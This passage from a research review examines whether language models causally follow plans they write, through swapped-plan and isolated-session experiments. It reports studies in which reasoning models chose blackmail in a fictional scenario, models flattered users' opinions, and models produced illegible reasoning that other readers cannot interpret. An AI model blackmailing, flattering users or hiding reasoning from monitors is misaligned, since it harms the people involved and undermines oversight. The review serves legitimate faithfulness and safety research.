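The limit of 1.5% assumes that the sessions receive identical prompts. If one session reads "chalet 3 of 6" and another reads "chalet 4 of 6", they can succeed without the plan by following a fixed convention, such as taking the colour whose position on the list matches the chalet number. *DPBench* (2026), a test of coordination between models, includes a prompt with a similar rule, which tells even-numbered agents to reach first for the item on their right and odd-numbered agents to reach first for the one on their left.

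Models don't always find such a rule on their own. In one experiment by Yuan and colleagues, two copies of a model had to pick different targets without communicating. When the decoder always took the top-scoring token, they never completed the task, even when labelled "Leader" and "Follower". But when the researchers prompted the copies to work out a division of labour from the scene and their roles, success across the whole benchmark reached 99.6%, compared with 71.1% when they were prompted to predict each other's choices. A model that reasons at length before answering might work out a division of labour without being prompted.

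The order of the colour list also matters. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that one model often reasoned at length about what another would choose, then picked the first option on a shuffled list. The experimenter can make a convention harder to find by shuffling the colours separately for each session and giving the chalets arbitrary names instead of numbers. If each no-plan session sees only its own chalet's name, it can't work out where that name comes alphabetically among the others. The names shouldn't suggest colours, as "Ember" and "Birch" might.

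The no-plan arm shows whether these precautions worked. Three or more successes in 20 runs would happen by luck at most 0.3% of the time, so that result would suggest a convention or a leak. The experimenter can also give the sessions a shuffled plan, with the same six colours randomly reassigned. Sessions that rely on a convention might still choose six different colours, but would match the shuffled assignment in only about one run in 720.

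### Does the session use the plan or just obey it?

Developers train models to follow instructions, so a session that receives an outline naming the cook as the killer may make the cook the killer simply because the outline is in its prompt. It might do the same with a sentence written by a stranger. On this view, a large swapped-plan effect shows that the model follows text in its prompt, but leaves open whether it uses a plan as its own.

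The results from Li and colleagues support part of this objection. They supplied their plans in a developer message, which applications use to give a model instructions. In another experiment, they cut the plan to one sentence about what to look up first. Switching that sentence changed the models' choices by 86.7 to 100 points in the retail and airline tasks. Adding the rest of the plan didn't always strengthen the effect, and for gpt-5.4-mini in the retail tasks it reduced one of the two switching effects by 10 points. A short instruction can evidently change a model's choices as much as a full plan, so a large effect doesn't show that the model is doing anything specific to planning.

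However, causal use requires only that changing the plan would change the actions to match, and an obedient session meets that condition. The objection is right that the result doesn't show whether the session treats the plan as its own. Within-trace tests can help to answer the separate question of whether the result carries over to the session that wrote the plan.

Removing the instruction to follow the plan would narrow the uncertainty. *DCAS* gives its coding model this instruction whether that model or a stronger one wrote the plan. That is reasonable in a study of whether plans help, but a test of whether the model uses its plan could include the plan without the instruction, or place it where the model's own earlier text would normally appear. If the swapped-plan effect fell from 70 points to 10 without the instruction, most of the original effect would have depended on it.

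The experimenter can also look for effects that the outline doesn't specify. Suppose the outline reveals the doctor as the culprit in chapter seven but doesn't mention clues in chapter three. If chapter three contains a hidden clue against the doctor when written from this outline, and one against the cook when written from the swapped outline, then the outline has affected a choice it didn't specify. A model that is good at interpreting instructions might do the same, so this doesn't eliminate the objection. But following instructions in this way includes most of what people mean by using a plan.

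### When the model works the plan out again

A session in the no-plan arm may make its own plan before writing the chapter. For example, it may read the premise and decide in its reasoning that the doctor should be the killer, as in the outline it wasn't given. The chapter will then match that outline and the own-plan effect will be small, even though the session depended heavily on its new plan.

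Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of recovery within single traces in *Thought Branches*. They gave four reasoning models a fictional scenario in which the model could resort to blackmail, removed sentences from the resulting reasoning, and had the model continue from that point 100 times per sentence. Removed ideas often came back later. When the researchers removed a sentence only once, planning sentences seemed no more important than other kinds. In continuations where the idea never returned, however, planning sentences had a clearly larger effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

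*Thought Anchors* (2025) explains that such a comparison is uninformative if the model replaces a sentence with a similar one, because the two versions barely differ. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing single steps of reasoning had little effect, and attributes this to the model recovering the answer from the remaining steps. A fresh session doesn't have those steps, but it has the same task and weights, which may be enough to produce the outline again.

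If the reasoning is visible, the experimenter can record any new plan it contains. Runs are most useful when the new plan differs from the saved one. If the culprit is the doctor in the saved outline but the cook in both the new plan and the chapter, the session probably relied on its new plan. This is only a correlation, because the same disposition could have led the model to choose the cook both times. Discarding the runs in which the new plan matches the saved one would also be misleading, because the model made less typical choices in the remaining runs.

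The swapped-plan arm is less vulnerable because the session receives a competing plan instead of a gap to fill. If the model derives the original plan again anyway, the swapped-plan effect shows which plan it usually follows. The chalet task also limits the problem, because a session can invent a new assignment of colours but, without a convention, cannot make the other five sessions invent the same one. None of these measures would detect a plan that the model forms without writing it down, so detecting one would require other kinds of evidence.

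A small own-plan effect matters to users who delete steps from an agent's plan, even if the effect is small because the agent re-derives those steps. If a user deletes step three and the agent reliably works it out again, the deletion gives the user no control. An explicit instruction not to do step three might still work.

### Unusual prompts and worse plans

An executing session may behave differently because its prompt is strange. Models are rarely asked to write chapter seven of a story without its outline or earlier chapters. A swapped outline can also be strange, especially if it makes the cook the culprit after six chapters of clues against the doctor.

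Macar and colleagues found that unnatural text can make a model's reasoning seem less influential than it is. They tried to discourage a model from blackmail by inserting sentences into its reasoning that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model itself produced at that point, selected for the same meaning, had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. A plan swap that fails to change the model's behavior is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its plans, because it may have treated the new text as a mistake.

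The distortion can also make an effect look larger. A fresh session that receives little besides an outline may give the outline more weight than a session that also contains six chapters of story. Mehta and Datta point out that removing a plan from an agent's history also changes the history's length, the position of every later word and the structure of the conversation. These changes can add to or cancel the effect of the plan's content, so the measured difference isn't an upper limit on that effect.

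Comparing the own-plan and swapped-plan arms avoids much of this, since both prompts contain an outline of the same form. The swapped outline is even more natural if it comes from a run in which the model named the cook without being asked.

The swapped plan may also be worse. If the model chose the doctor for its outline because the doctor makes the better ending, then a model that rejects the cook in a later session may be correcting a bad plan. *From Plan to Action* documents similar behaviour in agents that fix software bugs. Under the standard plan, the agent finds the relevant code, reproduces the bug, patches it and checks the patch. When the researchers put the patching step before the reproduction step, one model, Devstral-small, often reproduced the bug first anyway, as it did without a plan.

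A bad plan can also affect results without the agent following it. Agents given a plan without the bug-reproduction step succeeded less often than agents given no plan. In 349 cases, DeepSeek-R1 responded to this shorter plan with malformed tool commands, which the plan hadn't asked for. A drop in success under a swapped plan is therefore a poor measure of plan use. The experimenter should score whether the chapters contain the choices from the swapped-in plan, and judge the quality of the story separately.

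Tasks with equally good alternatives reduce this problem. When Li and colleagues let retail and airline tasks run to completion, the difference in success between the two plans ranged from −7.7 to +5.1 points across models and domains, and every interval included zero. Those intervals are too wide to show that the plans were equally good, but they don't clearly show that either was worse. Shuffling the chalet colours reduces the problem further, because every assignment satisfies the task equally well.

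Some runs of the mystery will produce an outline that names the doctor as the killer, and others one that names the cook, so the experimenter can swap the killer in both directions. If sessions follow a change to the doctor more often than a change to the cook, the model probably favors the doctor as an ending. If they depart from both swapped outlines equally often, the quality of the ending is less likely to be the reason. In the settings example, 94% of chapters follow the original outline and 90% follow the swapped one. The four-point gap could come from poorer settings, clashes with the rest of the outline, a bias toward the model's own plan, or chance.

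### Reading the results together

In this table, "large" and "small" describe an effect as a share of the maximum possible effect, with thresholds set before the experiment. An own-plan effect of 6 points is large if the maximum possible is 7, but it is uninformative if its uncertainty is also 6 points.

| Result | Reading it supports | Rival reading that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Large own-plan effect, large swapped-plan effect | The plan's text causes the sessions to act as it directs | The sessions would obey any instruction in the prompt |
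| High no-plan match with little room for an own-plan effect, large swapped-plan effect | The model follows the plan it receives, but would usually have made the original choices anyway | The sessions would obey any instruction in the prompt |
| High no-plan match, small swapped-plan effect | A shared disposition produces both the plan and the actions | The sessions rejected a plan that was worse or out of place, or worked out the original plan again |
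| Large own-plan effect, small swapped-plan effect | The model uses plans that fit its other preferences | The swapped plan was worse, or conflicted with text passed from earlier steps |
| Low match in every arm, both effects small | The plan has little influence on the steps when they run separately | The sessions lacked information that they needed to carry out the plan |
| Six different colours with the plan, almost never without it | The sessions coordinate through the plan's text | The sessions would obey any instruction in the prompt |
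| Six different colours even without the plan | The sessions share a convention based on names, numbers or list order | The plan leaked to the sessions |

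## What changes when steps are run without shared context?

Several research groups have split one task across separate contexts, mostly to get better answers or more trustworthy explanations. None of the experiments below replaced a model's stated plan to see whether its actions would change. But they show how much isolation alone can alter a model's work, which an experimenter needs to know before attributing a change to the missing plan.

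### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared three ways of having a model reason before it answers a multiple-choice question, such as whether The Shins became a band before Paramore did. Two of them use a single context throughout. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes its reasoning as a series of subquestions, such as when The Shins formed, and answers each one before asking the next.

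Factored decomposition also uses subquestions, but the model answers each one in a separate context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions. The model first writes a list of subquestions. In fresh contexts, it answers the ones that don't depend on other answers. The software passes those answers back to the model, which updates its list. This repeats until the model signals that it has enough information. The model then picks an option in a final context that contains the original question and all the subquestions and answers.

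The researchers hoped this would keep out influences that the model doesn't mention, such as a user's hint at a wrong answer.

The experiments used one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 300 questions from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions require several facts or steps, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. Two tests measured whether the final answer changed when the reasoning was cut short or had a mistake inserted. Two others biased the prompt, either by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by making "A" the correct option in every worked example.

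| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that change after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
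| Change in accuracy when every example has the answer "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Of the three methods, factored decomposition did best on the faithfulness measures and worst on accuracy, where it was only 2.1 points above answering directly after worked examples. Chain-of-thought decomposition looked more faithful than plain chain of thought when the researchers inserted mistakes, but less faithful when the user suggested an answer. The three methods differed little when "A" was the answer to every example, and the researchers attributed factored decomposition's small gain there to noise. Their overall ranking, which puts chain-of-thought decomposition in the middle, is an average that weights each measure equally.

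Both kinds of decomposition use subquestions, so comparing them gives the best indication of what separate contexts contribute. Separation cut the damage from a suggested answer by about two-thirds and nearly doubled the sensitivity to shortened reasoning. It had much less effect on sensitivity to inserted mistakes, where most of the improvement over chain of thought came from the subquestion format. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of separate contexts, because the model writes its subquestions one at a time in one method and as a list in the other.

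Running the steps separately also caused failures. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and repeated the subquestion without fixing it.

This kind of failure can be mistaken for success. In a further test, users described their own opinions before asking about a related topic. A model with no tendency to agree with them would have disagreed about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of answers with factored decomposition, compared with 4.7% with chain of thought. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the subquestions had probably failed to convey the users' opinions, so the model disagreed more often mainly because it lacked the information it needed to flatter them. The ski-hotel mystery could mislead an experimenter in the same way. If the model stops incriminating the doctor in isolated sessions,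 it may have stopped relying on the outline, or those sessions may not have included the fact that the hotel has a doctor.

Only subquestions and their answers passed between the contexts. A list of subquestions is something like a plan, since it sets out what to find out, but the researchers never swapped one list for another. Inserting a mistake tests whether the final answer depends on the earlier findings, but it doesn't test whether the model carries out the list it wrote.

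Later evidence for the method is weaker. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, rebuilt factored decomposition for three newer models and tested it on 100 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. They measured how closely the details that affected a model's answers matched the details its explanations credited. The method raised this score, where 1 is a perfect correlation, from 0.780 to 0.825 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.733 to 0.781 for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 0.622 to 0.717 for Gemma-4-12B, but all the intervals overlapped. They also measured how well the explanations helped another model predict answers to altered questions. Both Qwen models improved slightly on this measure, and Gemma got worse.

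These results are mostly in the same direction as those from 2023, but they are compatible with no effect. They come from different questions and measures, so they don't replicate or overturn the result on suggested answers.

Luo and colleagues identify a limit that applies to any test with separate contexts. The model still reads the full question when it writes its subquestions, so a stereotype can affect which subquestions it asks. For Qwen3.5-27B, factored decomposition did not reduce the number of influential details left out of the explanations. The researchers got better results by removing every detail that the model hadn't credited in its explanation and putting the shortened question to the model in a new context. This reduced the number of such omissions for Qwen3.5-27B from 12 to 6. It worked less well for Qwen3.5-9B, which credited different details each time it answered. The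 new context contained an edited question rather than a plan, so this experiment doesn't test plan use either.

### One move per call

Pushkin and Abbe took isolation further in their puzzle experiments, where each call made one move without any history, a method they call atomic decomposition. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. It has a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red pieces on the left, n blue pieces on the right and one empty cell between them. A piece can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one piece of the other colour to reach it. The aim is to swap the two sides, which takes

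(n + 1)² − 1

moves, or 143 moves for n = 11 and 195 for n = 13.

Every prompt gave a strategy that always works, which is to avoid any move that creates one of three losing patterns. The researchers compared atomic decomposition with two alternatives. In one, the model wrote the whole solution in a single response. In the other, called iterative restart, the model made as many moves as it could, and the software then gave the resulting position to a fresh context. They tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking.

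Atomic decomposition reliably solved larger puzzles than either a single response or iterative restart, for all four models and on both puzzles. For o4-mini and GPT-5.2, it did so at low reasoning effort, while the single-response runs used high effort. Iterative restart also keeps the context from growing without limit, so atomic decomposition's advantage over it suggests that a model's own recent moves interfere with its next ones even when the context is fairly short. Similarly, models did worse on the main puzzle when they first solved a tiny version of Checkers Jumping in the same response.

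However, isolation also made mistakes permanent. Without voting, o4-mini solved 14% of puzzles at n = 11 and none at n = 12. The researchers then sampled each move repeatedly until one answer led by three votes. This raised the success rate to 76% at n = 11 and 16% at n = 12, but the model still solved no puzzles at n = 13.

The voting method comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, who used it to complete a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves, with several calls voting on each move. They took the division into steps as given and studied how reliably models could carry the steps out. If the right answer has probability p, has only one rival, and must lead by k votes, it wins with probability

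pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Voting with k = 3 raises accuracy on a step from 92% to 99.9%, but if the model gets the step right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 23%. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed below 8% on every step for puzzles of up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it made errors more than half the time on a few steps once n reached 12, and one wrong step is enough to make the solution fail.

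Which steps are hard depends on the model and the position as well as the puzzle's length. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of puzzles at n = 13, all of them at n = 14, none at n = 15 and 96% at n = 16. Experimenters who compare conditions at only one size could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the size they chose.

Most errors in Checkers Jumping were unrelated to the choice of move. At one of the hardest steps for n = 13, o4-mini chose the correct move in all 50 samples, but the samples split 33 to 17 between two versions of the resulting board. The model tends to lose count when it copies a long run of identical pieces. Because it can fail a step while following the strategy, its success rate is a poor measure of how well it followed the strategy.

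Restoring some shared context helped. Pushkin and Abbe had the model predict eight moves in one response whenever its votes on the next move disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. This raised o4-mini from 0% to 80% at n = 13, and GPT-5.2 from 0% to 87% at n = 15. The plan stayed the same because the prompts contained the researchers' strategy throughout, so these gains and losses come from changes in the surrounding context and the voting.

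### When earlier errors lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied why a model's own earlier work might make its later work worse, using a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. On every turn, the prompt named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They call the sequence of words the plan and the dictionary the knowledge. They supplied both so that they could measure execution alone.

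If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time should have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its accuracy fell as it went along, and its chance of having made no mistake dropped below 50% within 15 turns.

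A longer context could have caused the decline, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of errors in the context to make further errors more likely. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations, and a conversation full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

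The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so context length was no longer a serious problem for them. Their accuracy still dropped when the history contained errors.

Earlier errors didn't have this effect on thinking models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking turned on stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may work out each turn afresh because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

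This finding suggests that isolation may help current models less, since most of them reason before answering. But the controlled evidence comes from one family of models doing sums, and Pushkin and Abbe found that separate calls still helped reasoning models.

In the same study, removing history improved performance while the plan stayed the same. The researchers let Gemma3 12B, running without thinking, read only the most recent turns of the conversation. The fewer turns it could read, the longer it kept going without a mistake. It still received the next word on every turn, so the gain can't have come from using the plan differently. Removing history works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, which isn't true of most tasks.

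### Errors that survive isolation

Separate sessions can prevent self-conditioning, but a step can still fail if someone passes the model a wrong result from an earlier one. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long data analyses, uses the term "cascade error" for a step that is correct in itself but fails because it builds on a wrong intermediate result. Failures specific to long tasks ranged from 52% of errors for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6, and cascade errors were the largest group of these failures. For example, if the doctor is the planned culprit in a mystery but chapter six wrongly says that he left the hotel, a fresh session can write a chapter seven that follows correctly from chapter six but leaves him out.

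Serval (*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, 2026) deliberately produced such an error. He had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a long series of records in one conversation and number each one. Around step 100, he added 10 to the number in the model's own previous answer. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When an exact reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count, usually after one step.

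Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, the uncorrected runs would have made no new errors, because each number was one more than the last. A fresh session given the wrong number as its starting state should also keep adding one to it. The experimenter therefore has to check the state as well as separate the sessions, or a mistake in the state may look like a failure to follow the plan.

Serval's other results show that extra text can also disrupt a model. Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in any of 20 runs of 400 steps without extra text. When he inserted irrelevant text before each step, it lost count in every run, though its handling of the individual records showed no clear change. Useful text could also cause errors. In all eight runs where he repeated the task's rules before every step, the model misjudged within 25 steps whether a record had appeared before. These results come from one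 small model, but they mean that adding a plan to a prompt could damage skills unrelated to the plan.

### Separating the effect of the plan from the effect of isolation

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* offers a theoretical account of when splitting a task should help.

 
The 2026 paper compares a single session, which reads the task and everything it has produced so far, with a chain of fresh sessions that each start from the task and a written summary. If the task is c₀ tokens long, the summary is s tokens and each step adds k tokens, the context at the i-th step of a fresh session is

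c₀ + s + ki

tokens long. Suppose the task takes 1,000 tokens, the summary takes 500 and each step adds 1,000. By the thirtieth step, a single session reads about 30,000 tokens, while a fresh session that runs five steps never reads more than 6,500. If accuracy falls steeply as the context grows, splitting the task should help. If accuracy barely falls, splitting only adds the cost of writing summaries. This calculation doesn't involve a plan, yet it predicts that splitting a task will change performance.

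Running steps separately can also make results worse. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), one of the multi-agent systems gives each agent the original question, the full plan and the results of earlier steps, and tells it to do only its own step. This closely resembles the whole-plan arm. Single agents did better than multi-agent systems when both had the same thinking budget. But comparing one agent with several measures the effect of dividing the work, not the influence of the plan.

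An ordinary session has both the plan and its own earlier outputs. An isolated session in the no-plan arm has neither, so comparing the two can't show which one mattered. Suppose an experimenter runs all four combinations on a long bookkeeping task and gets these invented success rates:

| | With earlier outputs | Without earlier outputs |
|---|---|---|
| With the plan | 60% | 85% |
| Without the plan | 50% | 75% |

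The plan adds 10 points in both columns, and removing the earlier outputs adds 25. Someone who compared only the ordinary session, at 60%, with the isolated no-plan sessions, at 75%, would wrongly conclude that the plan does harm.

Even those 10 points wouldn't show that the model followed the plan, because the plan might have helped only by mentioning a useful fact. To show that the model followed it, researchers would still need to swap in a different plan while keeping the earlier outputs the same.

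Agreement with the plan can also fall even when the model relies on the plan as much as before. Six chapters of clues against the doctor push a story towards the planned ending, so an ending written without them may match the outline less closely.

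## Can a fresh session act on a plan it did not write?

An isolated session may also depart from the plan because it can't tell what the plan means. Suppose the outline says that "the white coat comes off" in chapter seven. The session that wrote this line may have decided in its reasoning that the doctor would be unmasked, but the experimenter passed on only the outline. A fresh session might take the line literally and write a chapter in which the cook takes off a white coat to change for dinner.

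The separate-session test assumes that a session can do what the plan calls for using only the text it receives. If it can't, a low match rate is weak evidence about whether the model uses its plans. This is a real risk because *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* identifies the handoff from planner to executor as an important source of failure.

The most relevant evidence comes from experiments that give one model's reasoning to another model, though the comparison is imperfect. The second model has different weights, so it may use the text less effectively than a fresh session of the first model would. But it often receives the full reasoning, while an executing session receives only a plan.

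### Handing over reasoning a piece at a time

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models (providers) solve problems and gave their reasoning to four weaker models (receivers). The providers were GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen3-4B. The receivers had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

The problems came from three benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions that mostly depend on knowledge. ZebraLogic has puzzles in which the solver uses clues to fill in a table of who lives in which house and what each person owns.

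The researchers split each provider's reasoning into ten pieces of similar length. A receiver tried the problem with none of the reasoning, then with the first piece, then with the first two, and so on. At each length, they tested the receiver in two ways. In the forced-answer test, they marked the reasoning as finished and made the receiver answer at once. In the free-continuation test, they left the reasoning open so the receiver could continue it before answering.

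When given the complete reasoning, the receivers nearly matched the providers. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. One receiver, SmolLM3-3B, had solved only 10.2% of the ZebraLogic puzzles by itself.

The shorter excerpts show that the receivers often did something simpler than follow the provider's reasoning, so those results may overstate how easily reasoning passes between models. Cheng and colleagues compared the point at which each provider's text first stated the correct answer, which they call answer leakage, with the point at which the receiver first answered correctly.

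| Benchmark | Share of first correct forced answers that came before the text stated the full answer | Main explanation for success |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | The receiver copied an answer from the text |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | The receiver's own knowledge did much of the work |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | The receiver completed a table that the text had mostly filled in |

On AIME, the four receivers improved at almost the same rate as they read more, which suggests that their success depended almost entirely on what the text contained rather than on their own abilities. On MMLU-Pro, their scores differed before they read any reasoning, and their ranking stayed roughly the same through much of it. On ZebraLogic, all four started low, and when a receiver first got a given puzzle right, the text already contained 82.8% of the table on average.

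Free continuation gave a very different result on AIME, where 88.1% of first correct answers came before the text stated the answer. This figure may include problems that the receivers could have solved alone, so the researchers also looked at 494 cases where the receiver had failed without help and the answer had not yet appeared. In 235 of them, the text mainly set up an approach, such as a useful equation. In 234, it contained concrete progress, such as an intermediate result. The remaining 25 were mixed or unclear. An AI judge sorted the cases, and the researchers agreed with it on 42 of the 50 they checked.

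On ZebraLogic, receivers that could continue reasoning first succeeded when the text had stated an average of only 37.7% of the table. Partial reasoning can therefore help a reader reach conclusions that the text hasn't stated.

The leakage figures for AIME are approximate because the researchers searched for the correct number anywhere in the reasoning, and a number such as 24 can appear by coincidence before the provider has solved the problem. Such matches would date some leaks too early, exaggerating how often forced answers were copied and understating how often free continuation succeeded without the answer.

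### When the plan already contains the result

A plan can leak the result of a step in the same way. Suppose the outline contains the detective's whole speech accusing the doctor, and the session writing chapter seven copies it. The chapter matches the outline, but this shows only that the session can copy. A coding plan that includes the finished patch has the same problem.

The experimenter can check for this with a forced answer, by giving a session the plan and asking for the step's result at once, with no reasoning or tools. If the session can supply the result, the plan probably contains all or most of it. Making the same request without the plan shows how much comes from the model's own knowledge. Cheng and colleagues' receivers, for example, could answer many MMLU-Pro questions before reading anything.

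A plan has to state choices, so removing everything that looks like an answer would be a mistake. If the plan states "Chalet three is blue," the session should repeat "blue." When choices are arbitrary, copying one is a legitimate use of the plan, though an easy one. If an outline specifies only that a missing syringe exposes the doctor, the session has to invent the scene, so success shows that it can work from a direction as well as repeat one.

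### Whether different readers reach the same answer

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tried to remove answers from reasoning before passing it on. They told another model, o4-mini, to delete every sentence that stated the answer and to keep word for word every sentence that gave a hint. Five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters then answered questions using one model's edited reasoning instead of their own.

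On 100 MedCalc-Bench questions, which require calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes, the researchers measured how often two models gave the same answer, right or wrong. Sharing the reasoning raised this agreement from 25% to 66%. Individual models gave the same answer only about 20% to 50% of the time when the researchers changed how they picked words. In a second task, where models inferred an instruction from five examples, sharing the reasoning raised agreement only from 54% to 62%.

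Removing the answers mattered much more for some readers than for others. Without any reasoning, the smallest model got 10% of the MedCalc-Bench questions right. It got 39% with GPT-OSS-20B's full reasoning and 26% with the answers removed, so nearly half of its gain depended on seeing the answers. OpenThinker-7B rose from 18% to 40% with the full reasoning and reached 44% with the answers removed, a difference of only four questions. The edited text may still have left readers little to do, since deleting the sentence that states a total can leave in place every number needed to calculate it.

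The shared wrong answers are more informative for a test of plans, because several capable models might reach the right answer without help but are less likely to make the same mistake independently. When GPT-OSS-20B received the smallest model's edited reasoning, its accuracy fell from 45% to 24%. The text led it to wrong answers on questions it would otherwise have got right, much as a swapped plan is meant to move a session away from its usual choice.

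Agreement and accuracy can also change separately. When Pal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, agreement among the five readers of its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy stayed at about 30%. Likewise, a poor plan can still determine what a session does.

The experimenter can also find unclear plans before the experiment starts by giving the outline to several models and asking which character chapter seven unmasks. If one names the doctor and another the cook, the line about the white coat isn't clear enough to test. If they agree, the line may be clear, or the models may share a tendency to name doctors. Asking the same question without the outline helps to distinguish these cases.

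A single agreement can also be accidental. In Cheng and colleagues' AIME tests with forced answers, about a third of the first agreements among all four receivers came before the text had stated the correct answer. That share fell to about 8% when the agreement had to last through one more piece of reasoning.

### How much text does a reader need?

A plan is much shorter than the reasoning behind it, so it matters how much a reader can do with a little text. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a piece of reasoning as the probability that a model reaches the correct answer if it continues from there:

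pot(c) = P(correct answer | problem, c)

where c is the reasoning so far. They estimate it by having the model continue many times and counting the successes. In their main experiments, a few steps often account for most of the increase. Take the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1. It looks laborious, but the researchers point to an identity that makes problems like it easy:

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

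With n = 28, the answer is 28² + 3 × 28 + 1 = 869. Someone given this line doesn't have to work out the hard part.

Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B part of the reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written for AIME problems. Even the first 20% clearly improved its accuracy and let it solve problems it had previously failed. Reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B, which has a different style, also helped, but less. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B improved when they received the start of a solution by Qwen3-235B.

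In the second experiment, the text came from the clean summary that Qwen3-235B wrote after it finished reasoning. The first fifth of such a summary may reflect the whole solution, because the model has already worked through the problem. The same is true of a plan that a model writes after long private reasoning. The main text also doesn't describe a check for answers that already appear in the excerpts, so leaked answers could account for some of the improvement.

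Other results are less encouraging. When 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters received correct steps from stronger models on mathematics problems beyond their own abilities, each solved less than 9.2% of the problems. Correct early steps therefore don't always enable a model to finish a problem. Models with better benchmark scores were also often worse at recovering from misleading reasoning. These tests used different models and problems from Bachmann and colleagues' experiments, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

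A more accurate model does not necessarily write more useful reasoning, either. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and had two small models finish the problems from partial versions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate writer, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for how well it helped the small models. Accuracy and helpfulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39. Exceptions included Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate writers and also the most helpful. The ranking stayed similar when the researchers counted only text from before the correct answer appeared.

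A weaker model can fail to use very terse reasoning even when it contains the answer. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports cases in which a trace stated the correct answer to a mathematics problem and the model that received it still gave a different one. An experimenter who runs the steps on a smaller model to save money could therefore mistake that model's failure to understand the plan for evidence that plans don't matter. Using the same model in every session avoids this difference in ability, but the plan could still leave out something from the reasoning that produced it.

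### Text that works without its ordinary meaning

A fresh session may also be able to follow a plan that is unclear to anyone else. Some reasoning models mix strange text into otherwise readable work. For example, DeepSeek-R1 inserted the composer Sibelius's name into the name of a molecule while answering a chemistry question. If such text helps the model, a second session of the same model might use it successfully even though a person would learn nothing from reading it.

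A test of the model QwQ suggests that this can happen. The test used graduate-level science questions and scored QwQ's reasoning for legibility. A second copy of QwQ received only the reasoning up to the point where it became hard to read, and had to answer immediately. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%.

Cutting QwQ's reasoning at the illegible text also removed everything after it, and the answer is most likely to appear at the end of a trace. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, the most garbled excerpt also contains the final answer, 2. Some of QwQ's loss in accuracy could therefore come from missing answers or unfinished work, rather than from losing illegible text it had been using. A better comparison would cut readable traces at the same point and see whether accuracy falls as much.

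QwQ's illegible text may help it answer, but probably no more than ordinary language would. Across 100 attempts at each question, legibility had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct, averaging 0.061.

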